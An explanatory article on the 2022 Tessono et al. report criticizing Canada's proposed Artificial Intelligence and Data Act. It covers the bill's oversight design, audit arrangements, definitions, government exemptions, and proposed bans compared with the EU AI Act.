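# The 2022 report by Tessono and co-authors on independent oversight of AI in Canada

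## The report and the bill it answered

*AI Oversight, Accountability and Protecting Human Rights* (2022), by Tessono, Stevens and colleagues, criticizes Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA). Six researchers wrote it in the months after the federal government introduced AIDA in Parliament as part of Bill C-27. One of their main complaints was that the minister responsible for growing the Canadian AI industry would also police it. They wanted a regulator independent of that minister, rules for the government's own use of AI, bans on some uses, and the public consultation that the government had skipped. AIDA never became law. Bill C-27 reached the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology (INDU) in April 2023 and was still there when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025, according to openparliament.ca's *Digital Charter Implementation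 Act, 2022* (2022).

François-Philippe Champagne, then Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry, introduced Bill C-27 on 16 June 2022. The bill contained three proposed acts. The Consumer Privacy Protection Act (CPPA) would have replaced the federal privacy rules for private companies, and a second act would have set up a tribunal to hear appeals under it. An earlier bill, introduced in November 2020, had included versions of both, but it lapsed when Parliament was dissolved in August 2021. The third act, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), was new, and Scassa (2023) writes in *Regulating AI in Canada* that it surprised many people. The prime minister's published instructions to Champagne had mentioned AI only in connection with standards, international coordination, innovation and research.

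### How AIDA would have worked

*Bill C-27* (Charland, Savoie and van den Berg, 2022), the Library of Parliament's summary for legislators, explains the act section by section. AIDA dealt with international and interprovincial trade in AI systems, so it covered private companies but not government institutions. Most of its duties fell on the person "responsible" for a system, meaning anyone who designed or developed it, made it available for use or managed its operation. A bank running a credit-scoring program and the firm that built it could both be responsible.

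Section 7 first required the company to assess whether its own system was "high-impact", using criteria that cabinet would supply later by regulation. If the company decided that it was not, it had to keep a record of its reasons and had few other duties, though a separate one covered the handling of anonymized data. For a system the company judged high-impact, section 8 required measures to identify, assess and mitigate the risks of harm or biased output. Section 9 required the company to monitor whether people complied with those measures and whether the measures worked.

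Records of all this could be in general terms. Anyone who made a high-impact system available or managed its operation also had to publish a plain-language description on a website of how people used it, the kinds of content or decisions it produced, and what they had done about the risks. Under section 12, the person responsible had to notify the minister "as soon as feasible" if use of the system caused, or was likely to cause, material harm.

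The minister would therefore have relied on companies for most information about their systems. A company that wrongly classed its system as low-impact would have published no description and sent no notice of harm. The only trace would have been the company's own record of its reasons for the classification, which the minister would have had to request.

The minister's mildest power was to demand records. The minister could order an audit if there were reasonable grounds to believe that a company had broken sections 6 to 12 or ignored a demand for records. The company would either do the audit itself or hire an independent auditor, at its own cost either way. Tessono and colleagues criticized this arrangement. The minister could then order the company to address whatever the audit report raised. The minister could also order a high-impact system stopped without an audit, if there were reasonable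 grounds to believe that it gave rise to "a serious risk of imminent harm". Any of these orders could be filed in the Federal Court, after which it had the force of a court order.

Section 33 allowed the minister to designate a senior official of the department as Artificial Intelligence and Data Commissioner, and to delegate to that official any of these powers except the power to make regulations. The minister was not required to delegate or to set up an advisory committee.

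AIDA provided for two kinds of penalties but only outlined the milder kind, administrative monetary penalties, which a regulator can typically impose without a criminal trial. Their stated purpose was to promote compliance. Cabinet would decide which breaches they covered, how large they were, who would impose them and how a company could appeal.

The other form was prosecution. It was an offence to breach the duties in sections 6 to 12, or to obstruct or mislead the minister or an independent auditor, though an accused company could avoid conviction by showing due diligence. Sections 38 to 40 set out more serious offences, which applied to all AI systems, not only high-impact ones. One was possessing personal information for AI work while knowing or believing that it was obtained through an offence. Another was releasing a system while knowing that it was likely to cause serious harm, or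 being reckless about that risk, if the harm then occurred. It was also an offence to release a system with intent to defraud the public and cause someone substantial economic loss. The maximum penalty depended on whether the Crown proceeded by indictment, the more serious of Canada's two criminal procedures, or by summary conviction.

| | Breach of duties, or obstruction (section 30) | General offences (sections 38 to 40) |
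|---|---|---|
| Company, indictment | The greater of $10 million and 3% of gross global revenue | The greater of $25 million and 5% of gross global revenue |
| Company, summary conviction | The greater of $5 million and 2% | The greater of $20 million and 4% |
| Individual, indictment | Fine at the court's discretion | Fine at the court's discretion, up to five years less a day in prison, or both |
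| Individual, summary conviction | Fine of up to $50,000 | Fine of up to $100,000, up to two years less a day in prison, or both |

For a company with global revenue of $10 billion, the maximum fines on indictment come to $300 million and $500 million. A prosecutor would have had to win a criminal case before the company owed either fine.

Parliament would have passed much of the bill without knowing what it required, because many details were left to regulations, which Scassa lists. Cabinet (formally the Governor in Council) would have defined a high-impact system and set out how companies should assess, mitigate and monitor risk, when harm was "material", and who could act as an auditor. The minister would have written the rules on record-keeping and notices of harm. Until cabinet set its criteria, no system would have counted as high-impact, and sections 8, 9, 11 and 12 would have applied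 to nobody.

That outcome is plausible. Scassa points to Canada's anti-spam law, which Parliament passed in 2010 with a right for private parties to sue. Twelve years later, the government had still not drafted the regulations that right depended on.

The government left so much open so that the rules could change quickly. The preamble to Bill C-27 called for "an agile regulatory framework", and a cabinet can change regulations faster than Parliament can amend a statute. Scassa answers that agility comes from a working regulator that experiments, measures and adjusts, and AIDA created no such body. The largest gap narrowed later, when Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (2023), the industry department known as ISED, proposed amendments listing seven classes of high-impact use. These went to the committee with Champagne's letter of 28 November 2023, so the 2022 report addresses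 the bill without them.

### What counted as AI, harm and bias

The scope of the duties depended on a few definitions. The bill originally defined an "artificial intelligence system" as a technological system that worked at least partly autonomously, processed data related to human activities through "a genetic algorithm, a neural network, machine learning or another technique", and generated content, decisions, recommendations or predictions (Thomasen, 2023).

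The CPPA, in the same bill, used another term, "automated decision system", which covered only systems that assisted or replaced human judgment. Tessono and colleagues pointed out that some systems might fall under one definition but not the other. A system that processed data about something other than human activities might be covered only by the CPPA, while one that generated content without assisting or replacing anyone's judgment might be covered only by AIDA.

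*Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27* (Austin, Akinremi and Di Felice, 2023) gives the statutory language for "harm" and "biased output". AIDA's definition of harm covered three things that could happen to an individual: physical or psychological injury, property damage and economic loss. The definition opened with "means" rather than "includes", so the list was complete. A loss of privacy, for instance, was not harm under AIDA unless it also caused one of these.

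The bill defined biased output as "content that is generated, or a decision, recommendation or prediction" from an AI system which "adversely differentiates, directly or indirectly and without justification, in relation to an individual". The difference in treatment had to be based on at least one of the "prohibited grounds of discrimination" in the Canadian Human Rights Act, such as race, sex, age or disability. A hiring program that marked down applicants over fifty without justification would have met the definition. An exception covered output whose purpose and effect were to prevent or reduce disadvantages suffered by "any group of individuals", so a program designed to bring more disabled applicants to interview would normally have been exempt.

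That exception is the only part of the two definitions that mentions a group. In the rest, the injured party is an individual, a focus that critics later attacked. Charland and colleagues note that the text also used "serious harm" without defining it.

### The 2022 report

The report came out on 2 November 2022, four and a half months after the bill. Christelle Tessono, Yuan Stevens, Momin M. Malik, Sonja Solomun, Supriya Dwivedi and Sam Andrey wrote it. They worked across three research centres: the Cybersecure Policy Exchange at Toronto Metropolitan University, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy at McGill University, and the Center for Information Technology Policy at Princeton University. Tessono, the lead author, was then at Princeton. Michael Geist, a law professor who interviewed Tessono about the report on his podcast, described it as one of several studies contributing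 to a "mounting opposition" to the AI part of the bill.

It is a commentary on a legal text, and it contains no new data. The authors read the clauses closely, compare them with foreign proposals of the time (chiefly the European Union's draft AI Act and an American bill, the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022), and lean on other people's research where they need evidence about how audits or biometric systems behave. An appendix explains machine learning as a search for correlations, which a model can find without being able to tell whether one thing causes another. The recommendations fall under five headings:

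1. On public consultation, ISED should formally consult community advocates, researchers, lawyers and groups representing marginalized populations.
2. On oversight, the commissioner should be an independent agent of Parliament, meaning an office holder who answers to Parliament rather than to the government, and an independent tribunal should administer penalties and set out how to conduct audits.
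3. On government institutions, AIDA should apply to them as well as to private companies.
4. On definitions, AIDA and the CPPA should share one definition of AI that does not depend on particular techniques and will survive changes in technology.
5. On human rights, the bill should prohibit certain uses outright, including most automated identification of people by their faces, give people rights to object and to appeal, and protect children by default.

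All of the report's five headings except the consultation called for new or different statutory text. An independent commissioner with a tribunal would have required rebuilding the enforcement half of AIDA. Tessono and co-authors still proposed changing the framework rather than replacing it, and called themselves "encouraged by these initial efforts." The next year, Scassa concluded that Canada should scrap AIDA and begin again with a proper consultation.

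### The submission of 2023 and the testimony of 2024

The proposal reached Parliament's study of the bill through two later texts. The first is the *Submission on the Proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act*, which the Dais, a think tank at Toronto Metropolitan University, wrote for INDU with the McGill centre in November 2023. The Cybersecure Policy Exchange had by then become part of the Dais. The month before, the Dais and the McGill centre had presented draft amendments to over 30 participants from universities, civil society and industry at a one-day roundtable.

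The roundtable gives the submission a broader base than the report had, though 14 of the 29 people who agreed to be named belonged to the two host centres, including Tessono, Solomun and Andrey. The others included people from the Canadian Civil Liberties Association, OpenMedia and an industry group, the Council of Canadian Innovators. The submission states that being listed does not mean endorsing its contents.

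The Dais and the McGill centre set out five "areas of concern", which differ slightly from the five headings of 2022. They moved consultation from the list to the introduction, where they treated it as a failure that affected everything else. They added separate entries for the undefined term "high-impact system" and for group harm, which the 2022 recommendations had not raised. The two centres still preferred that Parliament appoint the commissioner, but would now accept an appointment by cabinet.

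Some of the 2022 report's language had also reached the committee through a witness, who on 5 December described the commissioner in sentences that follow the report almost word for word (House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, 2023).

Tessono, by then a technology policy researcher at the University of Toronto, testified as an individual by video link at the committee's 111th meeting, on 14 February 2024. She told members that her remarks built on the analysis the six authors had submitted to the committee the year before (House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, *Evidence*, 2024). In her five minutes, she addressed three of the five problems raised in the submission: human rights, oversight and consultation. She mentioned the exclusion of government institutions only to say that she would like to be asked about it. On the commissioner, she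 went straight to a cabinet appointment, which the submission had treated as second best.

Malik, who sat on the same panel, left the bill's contents to Tessono and presented the argument of the report's appendix. He told the committee to think of AI as "the instrumental use of statistical correlations" and gave the example of American life insurance. In the 1890s, he said, insurers in Massachusetts refused policies to Black citizens by citing their shorter average lifespans. He added that insurers may no longer use race, but they may still use a postal code that correlates with it.

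## Who would regulate, and with what powers

AIDA gave the industry minister the job of deciding when the use of a correlation like the insurers' postal codes breaks the law, and of making the company stop. Tessono and colleagues expected this arrangement to produce weak enforcement, and most of their proposals on oversight would take the job away from the minister.

### The case for an independent regulator

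The six authors argued that ISED would regulate Canadian AI companies while also funding and working with them. They quoted Mardi Witzel, an associate at the firm NuEnergy.ai, who asked how such a ministry could be "an impartial enforcer" towards "its constituent clients". They also argued that the AI and Data Commissioner would owe both the post and its powers to the minister, and would therefore answer to the minister's interests and find it hard to be critical. In their view, a minister who promotes AI has an interest in sparing AI companies trouble.

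The bill's text shows that the commissioner would have depended on the minister. It is harder to show the predicted result, that ISED would go easy on companies it had funded. The report cited no such case, and nobody had yet enforced AIDA. But even a minister who wasn't corrupt could have delayed an order against a company whose expansion the department had just funded, and the commissioner could not have issued the order instead unless the minister had delegated that power.

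Tessono and colleagues contrasted this with the Commissioner of Competition, who enforces the Competition Act and three labelling and marking statutes. The comparison fits poorly with their request for an agent of Parliament, because cabinet appoints the Commissioner of Competition and the Competition Bureau is administratively part of ISED. If that office is independent enough to serve as a model, an AI commissioner could also have worked from inside the department, provided the statute gave the powers directly to the commissioner and someone other than the minister made the appointment.

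AIDA's optional advisory committee would not have made up for the commissioner's weakness. The bill did not specify who would sit on the committee, for how long, or whether it would publish its advice. The committee seemed likely to meet only when the minister wanted to discuss something, and it would have had no investigators, budget or enforcement powers. The Canadian government had also already set up an Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence in 2019.

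### From Parliament to cabinet

In 2023, the Dais and the McGill centre set out three ways of appointing a federal regulator. The last column of this table shows where each one appears in the debate over AIDA.

| Appointment | Who decides | Existing examples | In the AIDA debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parliamentary | The House of Commons, the Senate or both, after consultation with all party leaders | Auditor General, Privacy Commissioner | The 2022 report's request, and the first choice in the 2023 submission |
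| Governor in Council | Cabinet, on the responsible minister's recommendation after an open selection process | Commissioner of Competition, chair of the broadcasting and telecommunications regulator | The fallback in 2023, and Tessono's request in 2024 |
| Ministerial | The responsible minister | Director responsible for the Investment Canada Act | The government's bill, before and after its 2023 amendments |

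The move to a cabinet appointment gave up a good deal of independence. The industry minister would still have recommended the candidate, and a cabinet that is funding the growth of an AI industry has much the same mixed motives as its minister. A fixed term and limits on dismissal could have protected the commissioner after the appointment, but the researchers proposed neither in any of the three years.

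Over time, Tessono and her co-authors asked for a regulator with more powers but less independence. The 2023 submission added a complaints process, audits that did not require prior suspicion of wrongdoing, and stronger protection for whistleblowers. In her 2024 testimony, Tessono wanted the commissioner to impose penalties, which the 2022 report had left to a tribunal. She also supported annual reports to Parliament and special reports on urgent matters. These reports would have given members of Parliament some control over a commissioner they had not appointed.

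### Three candidate bodies

The 2022 report's summary recommends both a commissioner and a tribunal, but the body describes three possible regulators without recommending one over the others.

One possible regulator is the Office of the Privacy Commissioner (OPC), which already answers to Parliament. It worked mainly as an ombudsperson, and Tessono and colleagues wanted it to check companies' compliance on its own initiative. They compared this role to that of the Canadian Food Inspection Agency, which investigates salmonella outbreaks, publishes warnings and coordinates recalls. Bill C-27 already moved partly in this direction. As Charland and colleagues explain, its Consumer Privacy Protection Act (CPPA) would have let the Privacy Commissioner issue orders and recommend penalties of up to $10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever was higher.

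Some participants in the 2023 roundtable favoured the OPC because it had expertise and infrastructure in place. Its expertise is in personal information, though, and an AI system can do harm without misusing any. A hiring program can discriminate on the basis of facts that applicants supplied willingly. The OPC would have needed people who understand discrimination and product safety. (In 2026 the government went the other way and proposed to move private-sector privacy from the OPC to a new digital regulator, according to Unpublished's *Carney government hands new privacy provisions to yet-to-be-established digital regulator*.)

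Another candidate was a new tribunal to administer and enforce AIDA. Tessono and co-authors modelled it on the privacy tribunal in Bill C-27, which would act only after the OPC had investigated. But the AIDA tribunal would also have set standards for audits and withdrawn products from the market. It would have needed inspectors and engineers to do this, so it would in practice have been a regulator.

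The remaining option was to extend the privacy tribunal to cover AIDA. A company that had trained a discriminatory program on improperly collected data could then face one tribunal rather than two. This would avoid duplication, but someone outside the tribunal would still have to find the problem and bring the case.

Under the CPPA, a commissioner investigates and gives orders, and a separate tribunal decides on penalties. This is safer than having one body write the audit standards, enforce them and impose the penalties, and it is close to what the 2022 summary asked for. A single body would have practical advantages, since investigators see where a standard fails and can correct it faster if they work for the body that wrote it. At the 2024 hearing, Tessono pointed to the US Federal Trade Commission, which she said could issue orders and fines, unlike Canadian departments working on AI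 guidelines (openparliament.ca, *Evidence of meeting #111 for Industry, Science and Technology*). But with a single body, the office that wrote the standard would also investigate a company and decide its fine. Tessono and her co-authors objected to ISED because it combined conflicting roles, and the 2024 version of their regulator would also have combined several roles, though promoting the industry would not have been among them.

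A regulator needs staff as much as it needs legal powers. The American Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022, one of the report's models, called for a technology bureau of at least 50 people within two years, plus 25 more in enforcement. The report gave no such figure for Canada. Its European example, a proposed AI board, would mainly have coordinated work between the European Commission and national authorities, so it offered little guidance on running an enforcement agency.

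### Who picks the auditor

Even an independent regulator would get much of its information from audits, and AIDA let a company audit itself or choose and pay its auditor. Tessono and colleagues wanted an independent body to choose the auditor, control the funding and set the scope of the audit. As evidence, they cited a "two-year study" of environmental audits but did not name the study in their text.

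The study is almost certainly an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. The report's description closely matches a sentence in *Outsider Oversight*, a review of audit systems by Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), which cites *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013). The Dais and the McGill centre cited the review for the same point a year later.

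Since 1996, highly polluting plants in Gujarat have had to hire an auditor every year to measure their emissions. Duflo and colleagues took 473 such plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly put 233 of them under new rules, leaving the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant its auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Plants under the old rules paid about 24,000 on average, which was often less than the cost of taking the measurements.
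- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning the plant.
- In the second year, the fee depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the engineers', and ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees.

Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of the false readings fell just below it. Auditors under the new rules were 23 percentage points less likely to file such a false report, a drop of 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the change did not come from picking more honest firms. Plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with almost all of the reduction at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

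This is good evidence that the old market for audits produced false reports and that a reform could fix it. It is weaker evidence for the 2022 report's specific claim that audits improve when the audited firm does not pay, because Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package and could not separate their effects. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses had an effect of their own. Duflo and colleagues also argue that higher fees without repeat measurements would have changed little, because auditors could have kept the money and gone on as before. Tessono and colleagues asked for independent selection and funding but not for repeat measurements, so a Canadian scheme built to their description might have left out part of what made the Gujarat reform work.

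Tessono and co-authors also repeated a small mistake from Raji and colleagues, who described the central fund as government money. The researchers who ran the experiment had raised the money for the study. The experiment therefore does not show whether taxpayers should pay for AI audits or companies should pay into a common fund.

The same conflict of interest arises in AI. Raji and colleagues describe an audit that HireVue, which sells automated job interviews, commissioned of its own product. The auditor reviewed the documents for one of the company's assessments but did not independently evaluate its data or models. HireVue also made people sign a non-disclosure agreement before they could see the results.

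The measurement methods used in pollution audits are harder to apply to AI. Two laboratories can sample the same drain a few days apart and compare the results with a legal limit, but two honest auditors can disagree about whether a hiring program is biased because they use different tests or different ideas of a fair result. Tessono and colleagues wrote that AI auditing had no professional code, and that it was not even clear whether computer scientists, statisticians or actuaries should oversee it. Paying auditors independently removes a reason to lie, but honest auditors still need to know what to measure. Raji and colleagues suggest that auditors ask whether a system breaks a particular law rather than whether it is biased in general. AIDA's definition of biased output, which was tied to human rights law, would have helped with that, though auditors would still have had to decide when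 a difference was "without justification".

Standards have since appeared for how an organization should manage its AI (ISO/IEC 42001, December 2023) and for the bodies that audit and certify that management (ISO/IEC 42006, July 2025). An auditor in 2026 can therefore use an international standard to check a company's procedures for finding bias. Neither standard sets a level at which a hiring program's results become unacceptable, so the auditor still has to get that level from the law.

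### The government's reply

ISED defended its design by arguing that policymakers and the people administering the law needed to work closely together because AI was changing quickly. According to Fasken's *A roadmap for AI regulation in Canada* (2023), ISED also planned to spend the first few years on guidelines and education before introducing penalties.

This argument has some merit, because AIDA's regulations did not exist yet, and officials who dealt with companies every week would have learned things that the people drafting the rules needed to know. But it is an argument for sharing information, which an independent commissioner can also do. The Dais and the McGill centre proposed that such a commissioner enforce the law while the government continued to make policy through legislation and regulations.

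Business critics had other worries. In *AIDA companion document overview and questions*, Sookman (2023) asked whether AIDA would hold back innovation with duplicate regulatory regimes. He also asked whether ISED should regulate AI at all and whether the bill lacked parliamentary oversight, so doubts about the minister's role extended beyond civil society. The risk of duplication counts against a separate AI regulator, since a bank would have to answer to one more agency, and strengthens the case for the OPC or a shared tribunal. Cost is another fair objection. Raji and colleagues cite an estimate that American public companies spent an average of $2.2 million each to comply with one law's financial reporting rules, and they warn that broad AI audits could be expensive for start-ups.

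By November 2023 the government had accepted part of the criticism. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED) acknowledged complaints that the minister had too many powers and a conflict of interest, and its amendments gave the investigative powers to the commissioner. The commissioner could carry out an audit personally or through ISED staff, enter business premises, copy data and test AI systems. An audit no longer required a breach to have happened already, only reasonable grounds to think one was likely. The minister could request an audit, but the commissioner had to refuse, with written reasons, if those grounds were missing.

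These changes made the commissioner more independent and eased the audit problem, because the commissioner no longer had to rely on an auditor the company had chosen. The commissioner could still order a company to audit itself or hire an auditor, at its own expense. The larger limits remained, because the commissioner still worked inside ISED as the minister's designate, and only the minister could order a company to fix a system or withdraw it. If the minister designated nobody, the minister would exercise the commissioner's powers. Tessono told the committee that the new investigative powers were "far from enough".

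### A biased hiring tool

A hypothetical case shows what the different designs would have changed. A Toronto company sells retailers across Canada a program that ranks job applications. The program has learned from past hiring decisions to rank applicants lower if they have gaps in their work history. Women who have taken maternity leave therefore rank below men with the same experience, and many never get an interview.

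Under AIDA as introduced, the company decides that its program is not high-impact and files its reasons. Rejected applicants receive a form letter and have no reason to suspect the program. An applicant who did suspect it had no process under AIDA for complaining to the minister. The minister needed reasonable grounds to order an audit but had no set way of obtaining them. Suppose a newspaper tests the program and publishes the results, and the minister orders an audit. The company hires the auditor, who wants to be hired again next year. The auditor reports that the lower rankings are justified because people with gaps in their work history had tended to leave their jobs sooner. The minister could order the company to address problems raised in the audit report, but the auditor found none. An emergency stop required a serious risk of imminent harm, and lost interviews would probably not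 meet that standard.

Under AIDA with the 2023 amendments, recruitment is on the list of high-impact uses, so the company can no longer easily classify its program as something else. After the newspaper story, the commissioner sends in staff, who find the bias by running the program on pairs of applications that differ only in the gap. The minister can then order specific changes, or order the company to stop offering the program if no change would bring it within the law. The earlier steps depend on the commissioner, but these orders depend on whether the minister is willing to act against a Canadian AI company.

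Under the researchers' scheme, with the additions of 2023 and 2024, the commissioner does not have to wait for the newspaper's report or any other grounds for suspicion. Hiring is a known area of risk, so the commissioner audits several ranking programs, using auditors whom the companies neither choose nor pay. A women's organization could also bring a complaint. When the audit finds the bias, the commissioner can restrict the program or recall it from every retailer, and either the commissioner or a tribunal imposes a penalty.

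Audits that require no prior suspicion would do more in this case than complaints. Applicants cannot see how the program ranked everyone else, and complaining takes effort even for people who know that something is wrong. Tessono told the committee that contesting the use of her own data, while she was a researcher at Princeton, had been financially, emotionally and physically exhausting. Raji and colleagues also cite research on a city hotline in which residents of low-income and minority neighbourhoods were less likely to report problems with their streets. A regulator that relied on complaints could therefore miss many of the people whom the 2022 report most wanted to protect. No regulator could audit every company, so it would need to know which ones used such programs. AIDA's public descriptions of high-impact systems would have helped with that.

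A recall would protect later applicants, but a woman the program had already rejected would still have no interview. The 2022 report separately calls for a right to appeal decisions that people make with algorithmic systems, which could help her.

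## Which institutions, systems and harms the law would cover

The Toronto company in that example sold its ranking program to retailers. If it had sold the same program to the federal government, AIDA would have covered less of the arrangement, and in one case none of it.

### Government institutions

Section 3 of AIDA contained two exemptions. The first excluded government institutions as defined in the Privacy Act, including federal departments and the national police force, the RCMP. The second excluded any "product, service or activity" under the direction or control of the defence minister or the heads of two intelligence agencies, the Canadian Security Intelligence Service and the Communications Security Establishment. Cabinet could extend the second exemption by regulation to anyone else in charge of a federal or provincial department or agency.

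The first exemption freed a department from AIDA's duties, but the company that sold it the program still had them. The second exempted the product, so a contractor working under the defence minister's direction would have had no duties either. In its *Brief on Bill C-27* (2023), the International Civil Liberties Monitoring Group, a coalition of 45 Canadian organizations, asked INDU to remove the second exemption. It warned that software built for an intelligence agency could leak, or that its maker could sell it in countries with weak AI rules.

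Tessono and colleagues gave two examples of government use of AI that worried them. The RCMP had used Clearview AI, an American service that identifies people by comparing a photograph with faces collected from the internet, and National Defence had used two AI hiring services. The hiring example supports their argument better, because AIDA might have exempted both the department and its suppliers. They call the RCMP's use of Clearview unlawful, which means an existing law already covered it.

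Tessono and co-authors also claimed that there was "no legal or constitutional reason" to exempt federal institutions. They were right, because Parliament can make rules for its own departments without relying on its power over trade and commerce, as it already does in the Privacy Act. The usual reply is that AIDA rested on the trade and commerce power, as the Dais and the McGill centre accepted in 2023, but Parliament doesn't need that power to cover federal institutions. The recommendation by Tessono and co-authors was broader than their claim, and asked for AIDA to cover "all government institutions". That would include provincial ministries, where the constitution does limit what Parliament can do.

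Deleting section 3 would not have been enough to cover government, because AIDA's main duties applied only in the course of international or interprovincial trade. A department that builds its own program to screen benefit claims is not trading, so Parliament would have had to write separate duties for government. The International Civil Liberties Monitoring Group expected such an amendment to go beyond what a committee was allowed to make.

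By November 2023 the two research centres had changed their request. They acknowledged that AIDA covered only the private sector and asked for AI legislation that would cover the public sector and political parties. They also said that a commissioner inside ISED would be badly placed to oversee the rest of the government. This approach was legally sounder than the one in the 2022 report, but it required a bill that nobody had introduced. Bellissimo Law Group, an immigration law firm, told the committee that passing AIDA as it stood risked suggesting that only private AI needs legislation. The firm acknowledged the counter-argument that "we must begin somewhere".

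Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada defended the exemption on three grounds. The Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms binds governments to stricter human rights obligations than companies have. AIDA would still have applied to companies that sold high-impact systems to police, courts or health authorities. Federal departments also already had to follow the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a policy of the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees government administration. The Charter argument is the least convincing. The Directive at least requires work in advance, whereas people usually bring Charter cases after the damage and have to know that a system was involved.

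The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires a department to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the result before it starts using a system. The assessment is a questionnaire, and its result determines which safeguards apply. The department must notify people before decisions and update the assessment when the system changes. It must also ensure quality and provide recourse, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, dated June 2025. The Directive applies to about 97 institutions and to systems they developed or bought after 1 April 2020. It covers any system that makes or supports a decision affecting someone's legal rights, privileges or interests, even if an officer makes the final decision.

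Some of the criticism from 2022 and 2023 is now out of date. In its third review of the Directive, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat found that the focus on outside clients left out decisions about federal employees, and the two research centres complained that the Directive did not cover hiring. The current guide includes employees and gives a résumé-screening tool as an example. National Defence must follow the Directive, so it would have to assess a new hiring tool today. The Canadian Armed Forces and the Canada Revenue Agency do not have to follow it. The Directive also excludes national security systems, though under the guide, departments should still comply as far as they safely can.

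This table shows what would have happened to the Toronto company's program with different buyers, assuming it counted as high-impact. The last column uses the Directive's current scope.

| Buyer | AIDA duties for the company | AIDA duties for the buyer | Directive applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A retailer that runs the program | Yes | Yes | No |
| An ordinary federal department | Yes | No | Yes |
| National Defence, with the program under the minister's direction | No | No | Yes |
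| The Canadian Armed Forces, with the program under the minister's direction | No | No | No |

The Directive is still a policy rather than a statute, and the Dais and the McGill centre objected that it was not legally enforceable. Departments must offer people a way to challenge a decision, so the 2022 report went too far when it said the Directive gave individuals no recourse. However, no outside regulator can penalize a department for skipping the assessment.

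### Defining AI

Tessono and colleagues feared that companies would escape the law by arguing over definitions. AIDA and the CPPA listed different techniques, so a company might claim that it used none of those on one list. The bill's wording makes this harder than they suggested, because both lists ended with a general phrase that would have covered a neural network under a new name. The law firm AHBL quotes AIDA's phrase as "or another technique", and Charland and colleagues record the CPPA's as "or other technique".

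A narrower version of the argument still holds. The six authors also expected companies to claim that their technique was not *similar* to those on the list, and courts sometimes read a general phrase at the end of a list as covering only things of the same kind. For example, a lender might score applicants with fixed rules that its staff wrote by hand. The CPPA's list included "a rules-based system", so it covered the lender's program. AIDA's list included only methods that learn or search for a solution, so the lender could have argued that handwritten rules were not similar to them.

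The CPPA's test was whether a system assisted or replaced human judgment. Tessono and co-authors pointed out that this test might miss decisions that had never needed human judgment. One such decision could be which of several thousand posts each user of a social network sees first.

Tessono and her co-authors proposed defining systems by their applications, meaning outputs such as predictions and recommendations, instead of by listing techniques. AIDA's definition already ended with those outputs, so the change would mostly have meant deleting the list of techniques. They also wanted the law to address the ways rules learned from data fail, such as unrepresentative data, bad proxies, weak signals and changes in context. These are useful for an auditor to check but less useful in a definition, because a company has to know whether the law applies before it knows how its program fails.

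In November 2023 the government largely accepted the point for AIDA. Its amended definition covered a system that, "using a model, makes inferences in order to generate output", and dropped both the list of techniques and the restriction to data about human activities. The two research centres welcomed the change, but AIDA and the CPPA still had different definitions. ISED chose the word "inferences" to separate AI from ordinary software, so the lender with handwritten rules could have newly argued that its system made no inferences and fell outside AIDA.

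The Directive shows that defining systems by function can work. It covers systems that assist or replace judgment, whatever technique they use. The guide excludes a program that only checks whether an applicant is 18 when a regulation sets that age, but includes one that applies criteria officials developed from their own experience. The lender's scoring rules would meet that test.

### Bans and high-impact classes

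AIDA did not ban any type of AI use outright. Its general offences covered illegally obtained data, fraud and the knowing or reckless release of a system likely to cause serious harm. Outside those offences, a company could have sold face recognition to any buyer.

Tessono and colleagues wanted Parliament to prohibit most automated identification of people by their faces or other biometric data, systems that exploit people's age or disability, and social scoring by public authorities. Social scoring means rating people on their behaviour and then treating them worse because of it. These bans depended on the report's request that the law cover government institutions, because the ban on social scoring applied only to public authorities and police use was a main reason for the ban on face identification. If AIDA had contained both bans but kept its exemptions, neither would have bound a federal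 department or the RCMP.

Much of this came from the European Union's draft AI Act. The final Act came into force in August 2024, and its first prohibitions have applied since February 2025. The Canadian government's 2023 amendments took a different approach and listed some of the same uses as high-impact.

| Use | What the researchers wanted | Canada's 2023 amendments | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
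| Identifying people by biometric data | Ban, with very few exceptions | High-impact, unless people consent to a check of their identity | Ban on real-time use by police in public places, with exceptions; other remote identification is mostly high-risk |
| Inferring someone's state of mind from biometric data | Ban (added in 2023) | High-impact | Ban at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons; otherwise mostly high-risk |
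| Social scoring | Ban for public authorities, where it leads to unjustified treatment | No ban | Ban for public and private bodies, under similar conditions |
| Exploiting vulnerable people | Ban, for age and disability | No ban | Ban where it distorts behaviour and is likely to cause significant harm; also covers social or economic situation |

The EU Act goes further than the 2022 report in restricting social scoring, but it restricts facial recognition much more narrowly. Its ban on real-time identification by police would not have stopped the RCMP from using Clearview, because officers use it to search with a photograph they already have. The Act's separate ban on building face databases by indiscriminate scraping would have been more relevant. Tessono and her co-authors allowed for "a very limited set of exceptions" to their ban but did not name them. Judging by the EU Act, the effect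 of a Canadian ban would have depended mostly on those exceptions.

The government's seven high-impact classes covered AI used in:

- employment decisions
- decisions about whether to provide a service to someone, at what price and in what order
- biometric identification and the assessment of behaviour or state of mind
- moderating and ranking content online
- health care and emergency services, apart from medical devices
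- decisions by courts and administrative bodies
- police work

A company with a product in one of these classes would have had to assess its effects, reduce the risks, test whether its efforts to reduce them worked, and allow for human oversight. ISED intended the effort to match the risk, so a minor tool within a class would have required little effort. Cabinet would have been able to add, change or delete classes.

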